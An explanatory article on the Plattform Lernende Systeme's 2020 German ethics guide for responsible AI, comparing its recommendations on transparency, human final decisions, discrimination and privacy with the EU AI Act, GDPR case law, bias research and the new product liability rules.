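# The Ethik-Briefing of Plattform Lernende Systeme: a German guide to responsible AI

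## What the guide is and how it is built

The *Ethik-Briefing* ("ethics briefing") by Jessica Heesen and three co-authors is a 31-page German white paper on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts that Germany's research ministry founded, published it in October 2020. The paper names three values: self-determination, justice, and the protection of privacy and personality. Under each, it lists measures for the companies that develop and sell AI, the organisations that use it, the people it affects, and politicians.

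The Ethik-Briefing is a voluntary guide. It describes its measures as prompts, and readers choose among them after weighing the case at hand. It also acknowledges that careful design is necessary but not always enough, because people and machines fail and some people will misuse a system. The EU had no law written specifically for AI when the guide came out, but the European Commission proposed one the following year.

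### The platform and the authors

The ministry set up the platform in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, which still houses its office. The platform's progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, puts its membership at just under 200 people from research, business and civil society. They work unpaid in seven working groups, on subjects from health care to robots that learn. The research minister and the president of acatech jointly chair the steering committee, which sets the platform's direction. Since July 2025 the chairs have been Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert. Eckert, a computer security researcher, had belonged since 2017 to the working group that produced the guide (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025).

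A minister co-chairs the platform, her ministry appoints its steering committee, and managers from SAP, Bosch and Infineon sit on that committee. These ties somewhat qualify the platform's description of itself as an independent broker. One of the platform's stated aims is to help Germany become a leading supplier of trustworthy AI. The guide fits this aim because its authors want AI systems to be trustworthy, useful and economically viable.

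But all four authors held university posts. Jessica Heesen led the platform's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics, and a research area on media ethics and information technology at the University of Tübingen. The platform has since split that group in two, and she now co-leads the one on law and ethics. Armin Grunwald is a philosopher of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and, when the guide appeared, also headed the office that advises the German parliament on the consequences of new technology. Tobias Matzner of Paderborn University had co-written an article on the concept of privacy the year before. Alexander Roßnagel was a legal scholar at the University of Kassel.

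In 2026 much of the platform's work concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. On 22 June the steering committee discussed their economic potential, the new kinds of cyberattack they make possible, and the government's AI roadmap, under which AI is to generate a tenth of German economic output by 2030 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). A white paper on agents in companies followed in September. According to the summary carried by the science news service idw, *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026), employees set an agent's goals and limits, monitor it, and step in when there is uncertainty, a conflict of goals or a safety-critical decision. This is looser than the guide's recommendation that developers leave the final decision to a person. *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen*, by Houdeau, Peissner and colleagues (2026), advises industry on the responsible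 use of generative AI. In October the platform turned to how large AI models could help robots from different makers work together, as idw reported in *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026). The guide also recommends interoperability, but so that customers can switch between suppliers.

### Why they wrote it

The Ethik-Briefing begins by arguing that a lack of trust is a main reason why people do not accept AI, and that a development process that takes ethics seriously should help to create trust. It cites two surveys. In September 2019 the BVDW, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, found that almost 75 percent of respondents wanted ethical principles to have a high or very high priority in product development. More than half of the companies surveyed said that ethics already had that priority for them. In 2020 the VdTÜV, the association of Germany's technical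 inspection companies, found that nearly 60 percent of respondents would forgo living in a smart home with AI, partly because they feared a loss of autonomy.

These figures support only part of the argument. They show that people say they care about ethics and that many dislike one particular use of AI. The companies' answers are self-reported. The case for the guide as a source of trust depends on people trusting a product more once its maker has followed a set of ethical guidelines, and none of the cited results address this.

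The guide also had a political reason. In its 2018 AI strategy, the German government committed itself to "ethics by, in and for design", and the Ethik-Briefing is presented as a contribution to putting that into practice. It does not explain the three prepositions, but takes the phrase to mean that ethics belongs in the development of a system from the start, as well as in its later use. It also draws on existing lists of principles, including those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the 2019 guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to acatech's press release *Develop and apply AI responsibly* (2020), many companies already knew that responsibility mattered but struggled to turn abstract values into practice. The guide is mainly for these companies, and three companies were interviewed about whether the values were workable.

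### From the common good to concrete measures

The criteria take up 17 of the 31 pages. Their overarching aim, which applies whatever the system does, is that people should always develop and use AI to promote the common good, balancing particular interests with the good of the community. The official English summary, Heesen's *Ethics Briefing*, also includes the word "always". In the press release, however, Grunwald said AI should serve "ethically legitimate applications" and "ideally" the common good.

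Under the guide's wording, a company that builds a music recommender or a tool for planning warehouse shifts would have to show some benefit to the community. Under Grunwald's wording, the product would only have to be legitimate, and the common good would be something to hope for. His version is much less demanding, but it seems more workable, since most companies build AI to make money and the guide contains no test for whether a given system promotes the common good.

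Below this aim come three basic assumptions, which the authors treat as settled before any discussion of values.

- **Avoiding harm.** Those who use AI must avoid harm to individuals, communities and the environment, or else keep it to a minimum where a small harm is justified by a larger benefit. Harm to life and health needs particular attention.
- **Obeying the law.** Systems, and the conduct of everyone who develops, provides or uses them, must comply with every law in force. In 2020 these already included the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.
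- **Technical robustness.** A system must be reliable enough that it never poses an unacceptable safety risk. The authors took this from the OECD.

The allowance for a small harm is easy to miss, because the English summary leaves it out and Grunwald said in the press release that damage must be avoided. This allowance makes the assumption a matter of weighing harm against benefit, but the Ethik-Briefing does not say who does the weighing or whether the people harmed must also be the ones who benefit. It also does not define "unacceptable".

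The Ethik-Briefing then defines the three values. Self-determination is the basic principle of democratic societies and guarantees all people the free development of their personality as long as they do not violate the rights of others. This wording closely follows Article 2 of the German constitution. Justice means granting all people their rights equally, taking into account what equal treatment and fair compensation require in the particular context. Privacy is an area set apart from the public and safe from outside interference, in which people can develop their personality and identity.

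For each value, the Ethik-Briefing sets out principles, "necessary prerequisites" and options for action. The principles explain what the value involves, the prerequisites are the technical and non-technical conditions for realising it, and the options say what a particular group can do. Under privacy, for example, one principle is informational self-determination, the right to decide who knows and uses one's personal data. One prerequisite is to collect and process as little data as possible. The matching option for developers is to train their systems, as far as they can, on data that no longer identify anyone. The table lists all the values, principles and prerequisites, with the main options for each group.

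| | Self-determination | Justice | Privacy and personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principles** | Promoting autonomy; taking responsibility | Equality; freedom from discrimination; diversity; fair access to the benefits of AI; sustainability | Privacy as withdrawal from the public; anonymity as privacy in public; informational self-determination; integrity of personal identity |
| **Necessary prerequisites** | Explainability; comprehensibility; variety of products on the market; open interfaces and interoperability | Duties to give information throughout development and use; clear attribution of responsibility and accountability | Transparency as a central demand of data protection; minimal collection and processing of data; privacy by design |
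| **Developers** | Build explainable systems; leave the final decision to a person; include open interfaces | Filter discriminatory variables out of training data or use representative data; disclose where raw data come from | Train on anonymised or pseudonymised data; set high security standards |
| **Providers** | Disclose the use of AI; enter products in a central AI register; train staff | Check systems for breaches of justice; set up ways to detect harm and react to it | Obtain consent and make it easy to withdraw; use anonymised data |
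| **Users** | Choose products that are open about their use of AI and that support a varied market | Avoid AI where the risk of discrimination is high; spot-check its recommendations | Obtain consent and make it easy to withdraw; use anonymised data |
| **Affected people** | Take up the information on offer and ask for more | Where possible, withhold data that could lead to discrimination | Give data only to reputable providers |
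| **Policymakers** | Write the principle into law; prescribe transparency where existing rules fall short | Set standards for certification and audits; give people a way to object | Adapt data protection law; require certification for risky applications |

Unlike some other lists of AI principles, the Ethik-Briefing does not include transparency or human oversight, the idea that people can monitor, correct or stop a system, among its values. It treats transparency as a prerequisite of two values. Under self-determination, transparency is called explainability, which means that people should know that an AI system is at work and be able to learn how it reaches its results. Under privacy, it means that people can find out how others collect and use their data, since otherwise they cannot meaningfully consent. The Ethik-Briefing considers a prerequisite necessary for the value above it, so it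 still requires transparency, but for the sake of these two values, and how much it asks for depends on who needs it and for what.

Leaving the final decision to a human has a weaker status. It is an option for developers, and the Ethik-Briefing asks readers to choose among options according to the case. The measures for developers and policymakers are both formally options, but the German wording obscures this a little. The sentences for developers are in the plain present tense (developers "design" their systems so that a human decides), which reads like a duty, while those for policymakers often use "can".

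### Two rules for applying the values

As a rule of thumb, the Ethik-Briefing recommends that developers give ethical principles more weight the higher the risks of using a system, starting during development. Ideally, they would also observe the principles in harmless applications. In the press release, Heesen gave the example of a public administration system that decides who receives social benefits, which in her view requires a very high sense of responsibility.

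The rule is sensible, but a developer cannot tell from it how risky a system is, or what "more weight" would mean in hours, money or features dropped. For grading systems by the damage they could do, the Ethik-Briefing refers to a 2020 companion paper on certification, which also had Heesen as lead author.

The other rule concerns conflicts between the values. The Ethik-Briefing does not claim that all three can be realised to the same degree, and accepts that realising one may mean cutting back on another. Its example is an epidemic, in which individual self-determination may temporarily take second place to equality if collective protective measures are urgently necessary to secure equal health care for everyone. Heesen repeated the point in the press release: "not all values can always be realised at the same time".

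In the example, the restriction is temporary, meets an urgent need, and serves another of the guide's own values. The guide does not turn these implicit limits into general conditions, and it does not rank any of the values above the others. The example also involves no AI, but the guide's own measures provide one that does. To check whether a recruitment system marks women down, developers need to know which applicants are women, but the privacy measures call for processing as little personal data as possible. The rule permits a compromise here but includes no guidance on how to find one.

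### Who the guide is for

The Ethik-Briefing sorts the people and organisations around an AI system into four groups. Developers are companies that build AI systems, including their staff. This group includes more than engineers because the briefing treats a company's strategy and its plans for making money from a technology as already having ethical weight. Providers put AI systems into their products but are not responsible for developing them. Users are companies or public bodies that use AI in dealing with customers or citizens, though a private citizen can also be a user. Affected people are those who directly feel a system's effects, including a company's employees and customers. German and European policymakers are an additional category.

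The Ethik-Briefing acknowledges that the boundaries between the groups are not sharp and that a person's group depends on the situation. A woman who works at a job centre is a user when her office uses an AI system, but an affected person when her bank uses one to rate her creditworthiness. The options therefore apply to roles, and one person may have several roles. Developers, providers and users are the main audience. Affected people get options too, but, as the table shows, these are mostly to inform themselves and be careful with their data.

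### The AI Act: terms and timetable

Several of the guide's recommendations now have a counterpart in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI regulation. As the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains, the law sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. The main duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and on the deployer, who uses it professionally. As of December 2026, only part of the law applies. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models (such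 as those behind chatbots) in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties, on 2 August 2026. Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse followed on 2 December 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

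The guide and the EU AI Act use the word "provider" differently. The Act's "provider" is usually the guide's "developer", and the Act's "deployer" is roughly the guide's "user". The law firm Orrick matches the terms the same way in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the job-centre employee's bank bought its credit-scoring system from a software company, the guide would call the software company the developer and the bank the user, while the Act would call them the provider and the deployer. In the guide, a "provider" is a company that builds someone else's AI into its products. The Act has no single equivalent, but such a company can count as a provider under the Act if it markets the resulting system under its own name. Private citizens who use AI for personal purposes are users in the guide but not deployers under the Act.

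## Self-determination, transparency and human oversight

Self-determination, the free development of one's personality, is the first of the guide's three values. In dealings between people, it has to be balanced against equality and justice. The guide derives two principles from self-determination.

One aim is to promote autonomy. AI can help people decide and relieve them of work, which may give them more control over their lives. It can also reduce that control when software makes decisions about people, especially if they don't know this is happening or on what terms. Heesen and her co-authors therefore want every use of AI to strengthen human self-determination. This is about as demanding as the aim of always serving the common good. Software that cuts a company's costs without affecting anyone's choices would not meet this requirement.

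The other principle is taking responsibility. People who decide for themselves must answer for what they do, and they may not shift their own duties onto others on the grounds that those others chose freely. The guide gives the example of a company that hides how it handles personal data in unreadable terms of service and then treats the customer's agreement as a free decision. The company is still responsible for protecting the customer's privacy.

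This principle is hard to reconcile with some of the guide's own options. The guide advises users and affected people to look out for AI and consider carefully whether to use it. It also advises affected people to ask for information and, if they do not get it, to complain alone or with others. But a job applicant can hardly avoid an employer's screening software this way.

### Explainability and comprehensibility

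Explainability means that people know an AI system is at work and how it reaches its results. How much detail they need depends on their role. The person who monitors the system needs the technical details, but someone affected by a decision based on it does not. When the job-centre employee applies for a loan, she needs to know that software rated her and which facts about her counted. The bank employee who supervises the software also needs to know how often it is wrong and for whom.

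Comprehensibility means that everyone involved can follow which data a system processes and why it reaches a particular result. Publishing the source code, the data or the goal that the system optimises is not enough, because someone also has to translate this technical information into terms that make sense in the affected person's everyday life. Most loan applicants, for example, cannot read code. If a system has learned from data, its code may not even contain the reason for a refusal, because that reason lies in the numerical weights it learned.

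A plain-language explanation of an AI system can be too simple. The start-up datanizing, one of the companies interviewed for the guide, tells customers from the outset that its text analysis tool uses AI, and calls the tool a "Swiss army knife". The comparison gives customers an idea of what the tool is for, but not of why it sorted a particular text as it did.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a similar view of what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the agency invoked trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The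 information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

The court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for instance whether she would have passed with another address. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

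An expert appointed by the Austrian court had asked for much more, including the formula, the woman's value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The woman could have used these to check the agency's account. The explanation that the Court of Justice requires is easier to understand but harder to verify, and she might need an authority or a court to find out whether it is true.

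The ruling makes part of the guide's demand for comprehensibility enforceable. It covers people subject to fully automated decisions, whereas the guide's demand covers everyone involved in the use of AI.

The AI Act's disclosure rules are also narrower than the guide's, under which providers should reveal whether and how far their products use AI. Since August 2026 the Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires providers to mark AI-generated content. According to European Parliament Research, certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. From December 2027, organisations that use a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people. Under the guide, the maker of a camera that focuses with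 AI should disclose this, although the Act does not require it.

### The final human decision

The guide asks developers to design AI systems so that a human always makes the final decision. It allows two exceptions:

- The system may decide alone if its decisions are exclusively, and with a guarantee, to the user's advantage.
- If a system neither interacts with people nor affects them, as in some industrial uses, it is enough that responsibility for the decision can be attributed.

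The first exception is poorly worded, because "user" in the guide usually means the company or authority that uses the system. Under that reading, a bank could let software refuse loans whenever a refusal was good for the bank, which can hardly be the intended meaning. The exception makes sense only if "user" here means the person affected by the decision. A benefits office could then let software approve clear-cut claims, as long as an official handled every possible refusal. The exception would not help in recruitment, because choosing one applicant means rejecting others.

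The guide illustrates the rule with a cancer treatment scenario in which AI systems help doctors to confirm a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and assist in an operation. The doctors and the patient all know that AI is involved. A group of human specialists decides which treatment to recommend, and the doctors make the important decisions in consultation with the patient. These conditions favour human control because several experts examine the same case and can compare the system's advice with their own findings.

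In an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Heesen discussed software that helps welfare offices allocate social benefits or look for fraud. She said that staff must understand such a system at least in broad outline and, as the "human final decision maker", be able to oppose its decision. The authority must make sure that the system it buys is reliable and does not discriminate, and developers must check the quality of the training data.

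One of her examples was SyRI, a program that the Dutch social affairs ministry used to identify people who might be receiving unemployment or housing benefits in error. A Dutch court stopped its use in 2020, mainly because outsiders could not adequately see or check how the program worked. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have resolved that objection, since SyRI only flagged people for investigation and did not itself decide on their benefits.

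The guide cites Article 22 of the GDPR as the legal basis for having a human make the final decision. This article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore sometimes allows a human to become involved only afterwards and on request, whereas the guide calls for a human to decide from the start. The guide's own exceptions do not include consent, which fits its position that companies may not use a customer's free choice as an excuse.

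The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the software's result. The Court of Justice of the EU made this much harder in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

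The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is already an automated decision when the score plays such a decisive role. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it.

If a bank employee had signed each of those refusals, a human would formally have made the final decision. The guide has no test for whether the human's decision makes any difference. Heesen's condition that staff must understand the system and be able to oppose it comes closer to such a test.

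The EU is revising the GDPR. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, and according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to agree on its own in February. The two can begin negotiating only after that.

### Do human reviewers correct the system?

The case for a final human decision depends on people noticing when the software is wrong or unfair. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

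They first recruited 528 members of the public to play job or loan applicants. Participants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict performance. The "generic" models, which took gender and nationality into account, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both characteristics out.

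Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair models no more than the generic ones, and neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. But the advice still affected their biases. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

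The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point well, but whether oversight perpetuates discrimination probably depends on the system. The experiment had no group in which the software decided alone, but a generic model would presumably have favoured men more strongly than the professionals did, since they often ignored it. The fair models took no account of nationality, so with them the bias came from the professionals. Human decisions therefore probably reduced discrimination when the model was generic and increased it when the model was fair.

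The experiment is a limited test of the guide's demand. The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals chose between strangers based on six characteristics. The generic models were also somewhat more accurate (91 percent against 85 in the hiring task), so people had a financial reason to follow them. Because the study concerns bias, it provides little evidence on whether a reviewer would catch a plain error, such as a wrongly recorded income. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, views human judgement more favourably, concluding from a case study of lending that it is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

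Beyond having a human in the process, the guide recommends training for employees who regularly work with AI, and spot checks in which a person judges whether the system's recommendations are plausible and fair. It also recommends that users keep checking the system and guard against trusting it too much.

These measures are mainly for reviewers who trust AI too much. The professionals in the experiment relied on it too little to benefit from good advice, and partly followed their own preferences. A spot check of the software's recommendations would not expose a recruiter who overrides them to favour applicants from his own country. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend clear rules on when to override the AI and regular checks of the final decisions for bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for such guidance. They also said they put their company's interests before their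 own idea of fairness, which suggests that training individual employees will achieve little if the company's goals conflict with fairness.

The AI Act covers several of these points in its rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their results, override them and stop them. These people should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a human to make every final decision, so the guide is stricter on this point.

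### A central AI register

The guide also proposes a central register where consumers could look up which products contain AI. Providers would set it up with other companies and the public sector, and would enter their own products voluntarily. The guide leaves open what an entry should contain and whether anyone would check it. Companies with something to hide would have little reason to take part. A complete register would also be so long by now that it would need a good way to distinguish consequential systems, such as credit scoring, from minor uses of AI, such as in cameras.

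The AI Act solves the second problem by concentrating on risk. Providers must register most of the high-risk systems on its list in an EU database before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. Much of the database will be open to the public, except for entries on policing and migration. The 2026 amendment changed the registration requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation. The database is still narrower than the register in the guide. People should be able to find a welfare office's software in it, but probably not a smart speaker.

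### Open interfaces and a choice of suppliers

The guide lists a varied market among the prerequisites for self-determination, because people can freely refuse a product only if they have an alternative. It warns that dependence on a single supplier can harm self-determination and justice, and can deter small companies from using digital services at all. It focuses mainly on online platforms, where the largest operator tends to win most of the market and can then impose poor terms on sellers. The authors expected powerful AI to strengthen the large operators further because it is expensive to build.

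As a technical remedy, the Ethik-Briefing recommends that developers include open interfaces, which let other companies connect their own software, and make systems interoperable, or able to work with other systems. A retailer could then replace its forecasting software without replacing its stock and payment systems. The briefing also recommends that providers and users choose, as far as they can, only products that support a varied market. This is a lot to ask of a small company, which may not know which products qualify and may find that the dominant one is also the cheapest.

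Policymakers seem to have more promising options. They can support start-ups, adapt competition law to digital platforms, make open interfaces compulsory and make it easier to move data from one supplier to another. The guide notes that the GDPR already contains a right to data portability, but suggests that this right could be adapted. Article 20 lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable form and take them to a competitor, if the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. It does not help a retailer move its sales records.

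The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of this gap. It requires cloud companies to let customers switch to a competitor and, for many services, to provide open interfaces free of charge. This helps companies that rent AI as a cloud service, but they may still have to adapt the new system to their business and retrain their staff.

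## Fairness, compensation for harm and privacy

Justice, the second of the guide's values, means granting everyone their rights equally. Heesen and her co-authors count equality before the law, human dignity, equal opportunity and freedom from discrimination as parts of it. Discrimination means treating equals unequally, or unequals equally, without an objective reason. A company does the first if it prefers a man to an equally qualified woman because of his sex, and the second if it gives a blind applicant the same on-screen test as everyone else. The guide contains no test for whether a reason is objective, which matters because an employer can nearly always name some reason for a rejection.

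Justice also includes diversity, fair access to the benefits of AI, and sustainability. Diversity means that the people who build AI should have different backgrounds and perspectives, and that the training data should include society's various groups. Fair access means that everyone should in principle be able to use AI systems and the data they collect and generate, and that the gains from AI should be spread fairly. Since AI, like any technology, will leave some people worse off, fairness also requires asking how to compensate them. Sustainability is a duty to preserve living conditions for future generations, and has economic, ecological and social sides.

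The practical advice covers these principles unevenly. Developers can form diverse teams and use representative data, but none of the options helps a company decide how to share its profits or how much electricity its models may use. Giving everyone access to the data that AI systems collect would conflict with privacy whenever the data concern identifiable people.

### The hiring example

In the guide's main example of discrimination, a large company's personnel staff use software to pre-sort job applications, unaware that it systematically rates women lower than men. The software was trained on data about the people the company hired over the previous ten years. Most of them were men, so it learned to treat being male as an advantage.

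The harm in this example can occur without anyone intending it. The software reproduces a real pattern in its data, and the mistake is using past hires as the standard for a good applicant.

As its main remedy, the Ethik-Briefing offers developers two options. They can filter out variables they consider discriminatory, such as skin colour, and disclose how they did this, or they can use data that represent the relevant groups well enough.

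Filtering often fails because of proxies, which are remaining features that correlate with the deleted one. Suppose that 10 percent of male job applicants and 60 percent of female applicants have had a career break, for example to look after children. If the software rejects everyone with a break, it invites 90 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, even though the developers deleted sex from the data.

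*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes deleting sensitive characteristics as generally insufficient for real fairness, because other data can act as proxies for them. A single feature, such as the name on a résumé, can reveal a person's sex, and so can a combination of features, such as a browsing history.

The developers could delete the career break as well. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this method, suppression, which removes both the sensitive characteristic and the features that correlate closely with it. But software can work out a break from the dates of previous jobs, and if the developers delete those too, the employer loses information about experience. The same paper points out that a person's group can be useful information. Software given the applicants' sex could learn, for instance, that a break predicts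 little about how well women do the job. Without this information, it applies one average rule to everyone.

European law usually treats accidental discrimination by proxy as indirect discrimination, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025). Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. The victims may not notice. A company can also use a proxy deliberately to hide that it is discriminating.

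The spot checks that the guide recommends to users would probably miss the problem too, because the career break is a plausible reason for each rejection in the invented example. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares the invitation rates of men and women.

### Why balanced data are not enough

Representative data do not help much if the past decisions in the data were unfair. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 300 people in each group were suited to the job. Its recruiters hired all 300 suitable men but only 150 of the suitable women. Although the records cover equal numbers of men and women, software trained on them would learn that half of the suitable women were unsuitable. Adding more records from the same recruiters would not correct this.

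Researchers call this label bias, because the error is in the outcome, or label, that the software learns to predict. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared its effects with those of missing data. They added biases to the training data from five tabular data sets, on subjects such as income, credit risk and reoffending, and two collections of medical images. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, changed a share of that group's good outcomes into bad ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. Then they tested the resulting models on data without the added biases.

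Leaving out members of the disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers usually assume. Label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm. The biases were artificial and none of the data sets recorded hiring decisions, so the experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in recruitment. But they suggest that counting the women in a data set is a poor way to check whether it is safe to use.

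The guide's example is a slightly easier case because its data describe only people the company hired. If they included equal numbers of men and women, being male would no longer be typical of a successful applicant. But if most of the women the recruiters hired had no career breaks, the software could still learn to prefer applicants without such breaks.

Making fairness a goal of the learning process alongside efficiency is a less prominent option for developers, but it seems more promising. They could require, for example, that suitable women and suitable men have the same chance of an invitation. To check this, they need to know who is suitable, and biased records are a bad source for that. They could instead require equal invitation rates for all men and all women. This avoids judging suitability but would be unfair if one group really were better qualified. The guide does not help them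 choose between such measures.

The AI Act does not settle this either. Once its high-risk rules apply, providers of recruitment software must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. Ceccon and colleagues object that the law does not define at all how providers should do this.

### When harm happens anyway

The Ethik-Briefing gives two examples of harm that can occur even if everyone has followed the rules: an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's treatment, and a company rejects an applicant because of their sex. In such cases, justice requires appropriate compensation.

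To limit such harm, developers should build in a safe way to abort AI-controlled processes and have an outside body classify and certify their systems. Developers and providers should keep records of the development process and the training data, so that someone can later trace and check a decision. Providers and users should give people a way to report problems and train staff to handle complaints. Policymakers can regulate which systems reach the market, check whether civil and criminal law need to change, and create the legal conditions for insurance against damage from AI.

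People can complain only about harm they notice. A woman whom the software rejects because of a career break sees her rejection letter but not the invitation rates. The employer could calculate these rates, so the guide's advice that providers and users should also look for harm themselves is probably more important here than a complaints office.

The AI Act covers part of this list. Among other things, it requires records for high-risk systems and a way for people to stop them. It is less strict than the guide on certification, since it lets providers of recruitment software assess their own systems.

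Liability has changed more. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends strict liability to software, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, in time for the new rules to apply from 9 December. The law is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. According to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, a law firm's overview of the draft, it covers only products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

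Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside a business. Manufacturers are liable for damage from a defective product even if they were not at fault. This only partly addresses the guide's concern with harm that occurs despite all care, because the product must still be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A system can meet this standard and still make an occasional mistake.

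Two of the directive's rules resemble principles in the guide. Heesen and her co-authors hold developers responsible for how a learning system changes throughout its life. Under the directive, manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for any harm this behaviour causes. They also cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning, much as the guide forbids companies to shift their duties onto customers through their terms of service.

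The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The guide recommends keeping good records, and the directive gives companies a financial reason to do so.

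But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. heise online's *Update for liability law* gives the example of an accident caused by faulty software in a self-driving vehicle. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own.

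Both of the guide's examples therefore seem to fall largely outside the new rules. The rejected applicant would have to claim against the employer under anti-discrimination law, which the directive leaves untouched. The patient would have to rely mainly on the insurance contract. If the patient became more seriously ill without treatment, a product liability claim is conceivable but would depend on a court finding the insurer's software unsafe.

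The directive also does not guarantee that an injured person gets paid. If the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, EU countries can use an existing compensation scheme or set one up, but they do not have to.

### Privacy

Under the guide's privacy principles, people have a right to withdraw from the public, and what this requires depends on the context. A doctor may store a patient's health data for treatment, but a company that collects the same data for advertising violates the patient's privacy. Anonymity extends privacy to public places, where people should be free from identification and systematic observation, although this can conflict with the interests of the community. Informational self-determination gives people control over their personal data. The integrity of personal identity protects people's words and images. It also protects them from false portrayals, including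 wrong predictions such as a profile that marks someone as a likely criminal.

The Ethik-Briefing gives two examples of violations of the right to privacy. The first is blanket surveillance of public places with facial recognition, particularly if the operator analyses the images for patterns of behaviour that reveal something about people's personalities. The second is combining such surveillance with social scoring, which rewards or punishes people for their conduct. The AI Act bans social scoring. It also restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places but allows exceptions, for instance to search for missing people.

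The other example is a voice assistant that records and evaluates conversations without an explicit and deliberate request. This violates privacy whether the company intended it or a technical fault caused it. It also harms privacy if employees listen to recordings without the speakers' knowledge. Consent is difficult here because a visitor in the owner's living room has probably never seen the terms of service.

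Most of the measures aim to reduce how much a company can learn about individuals:

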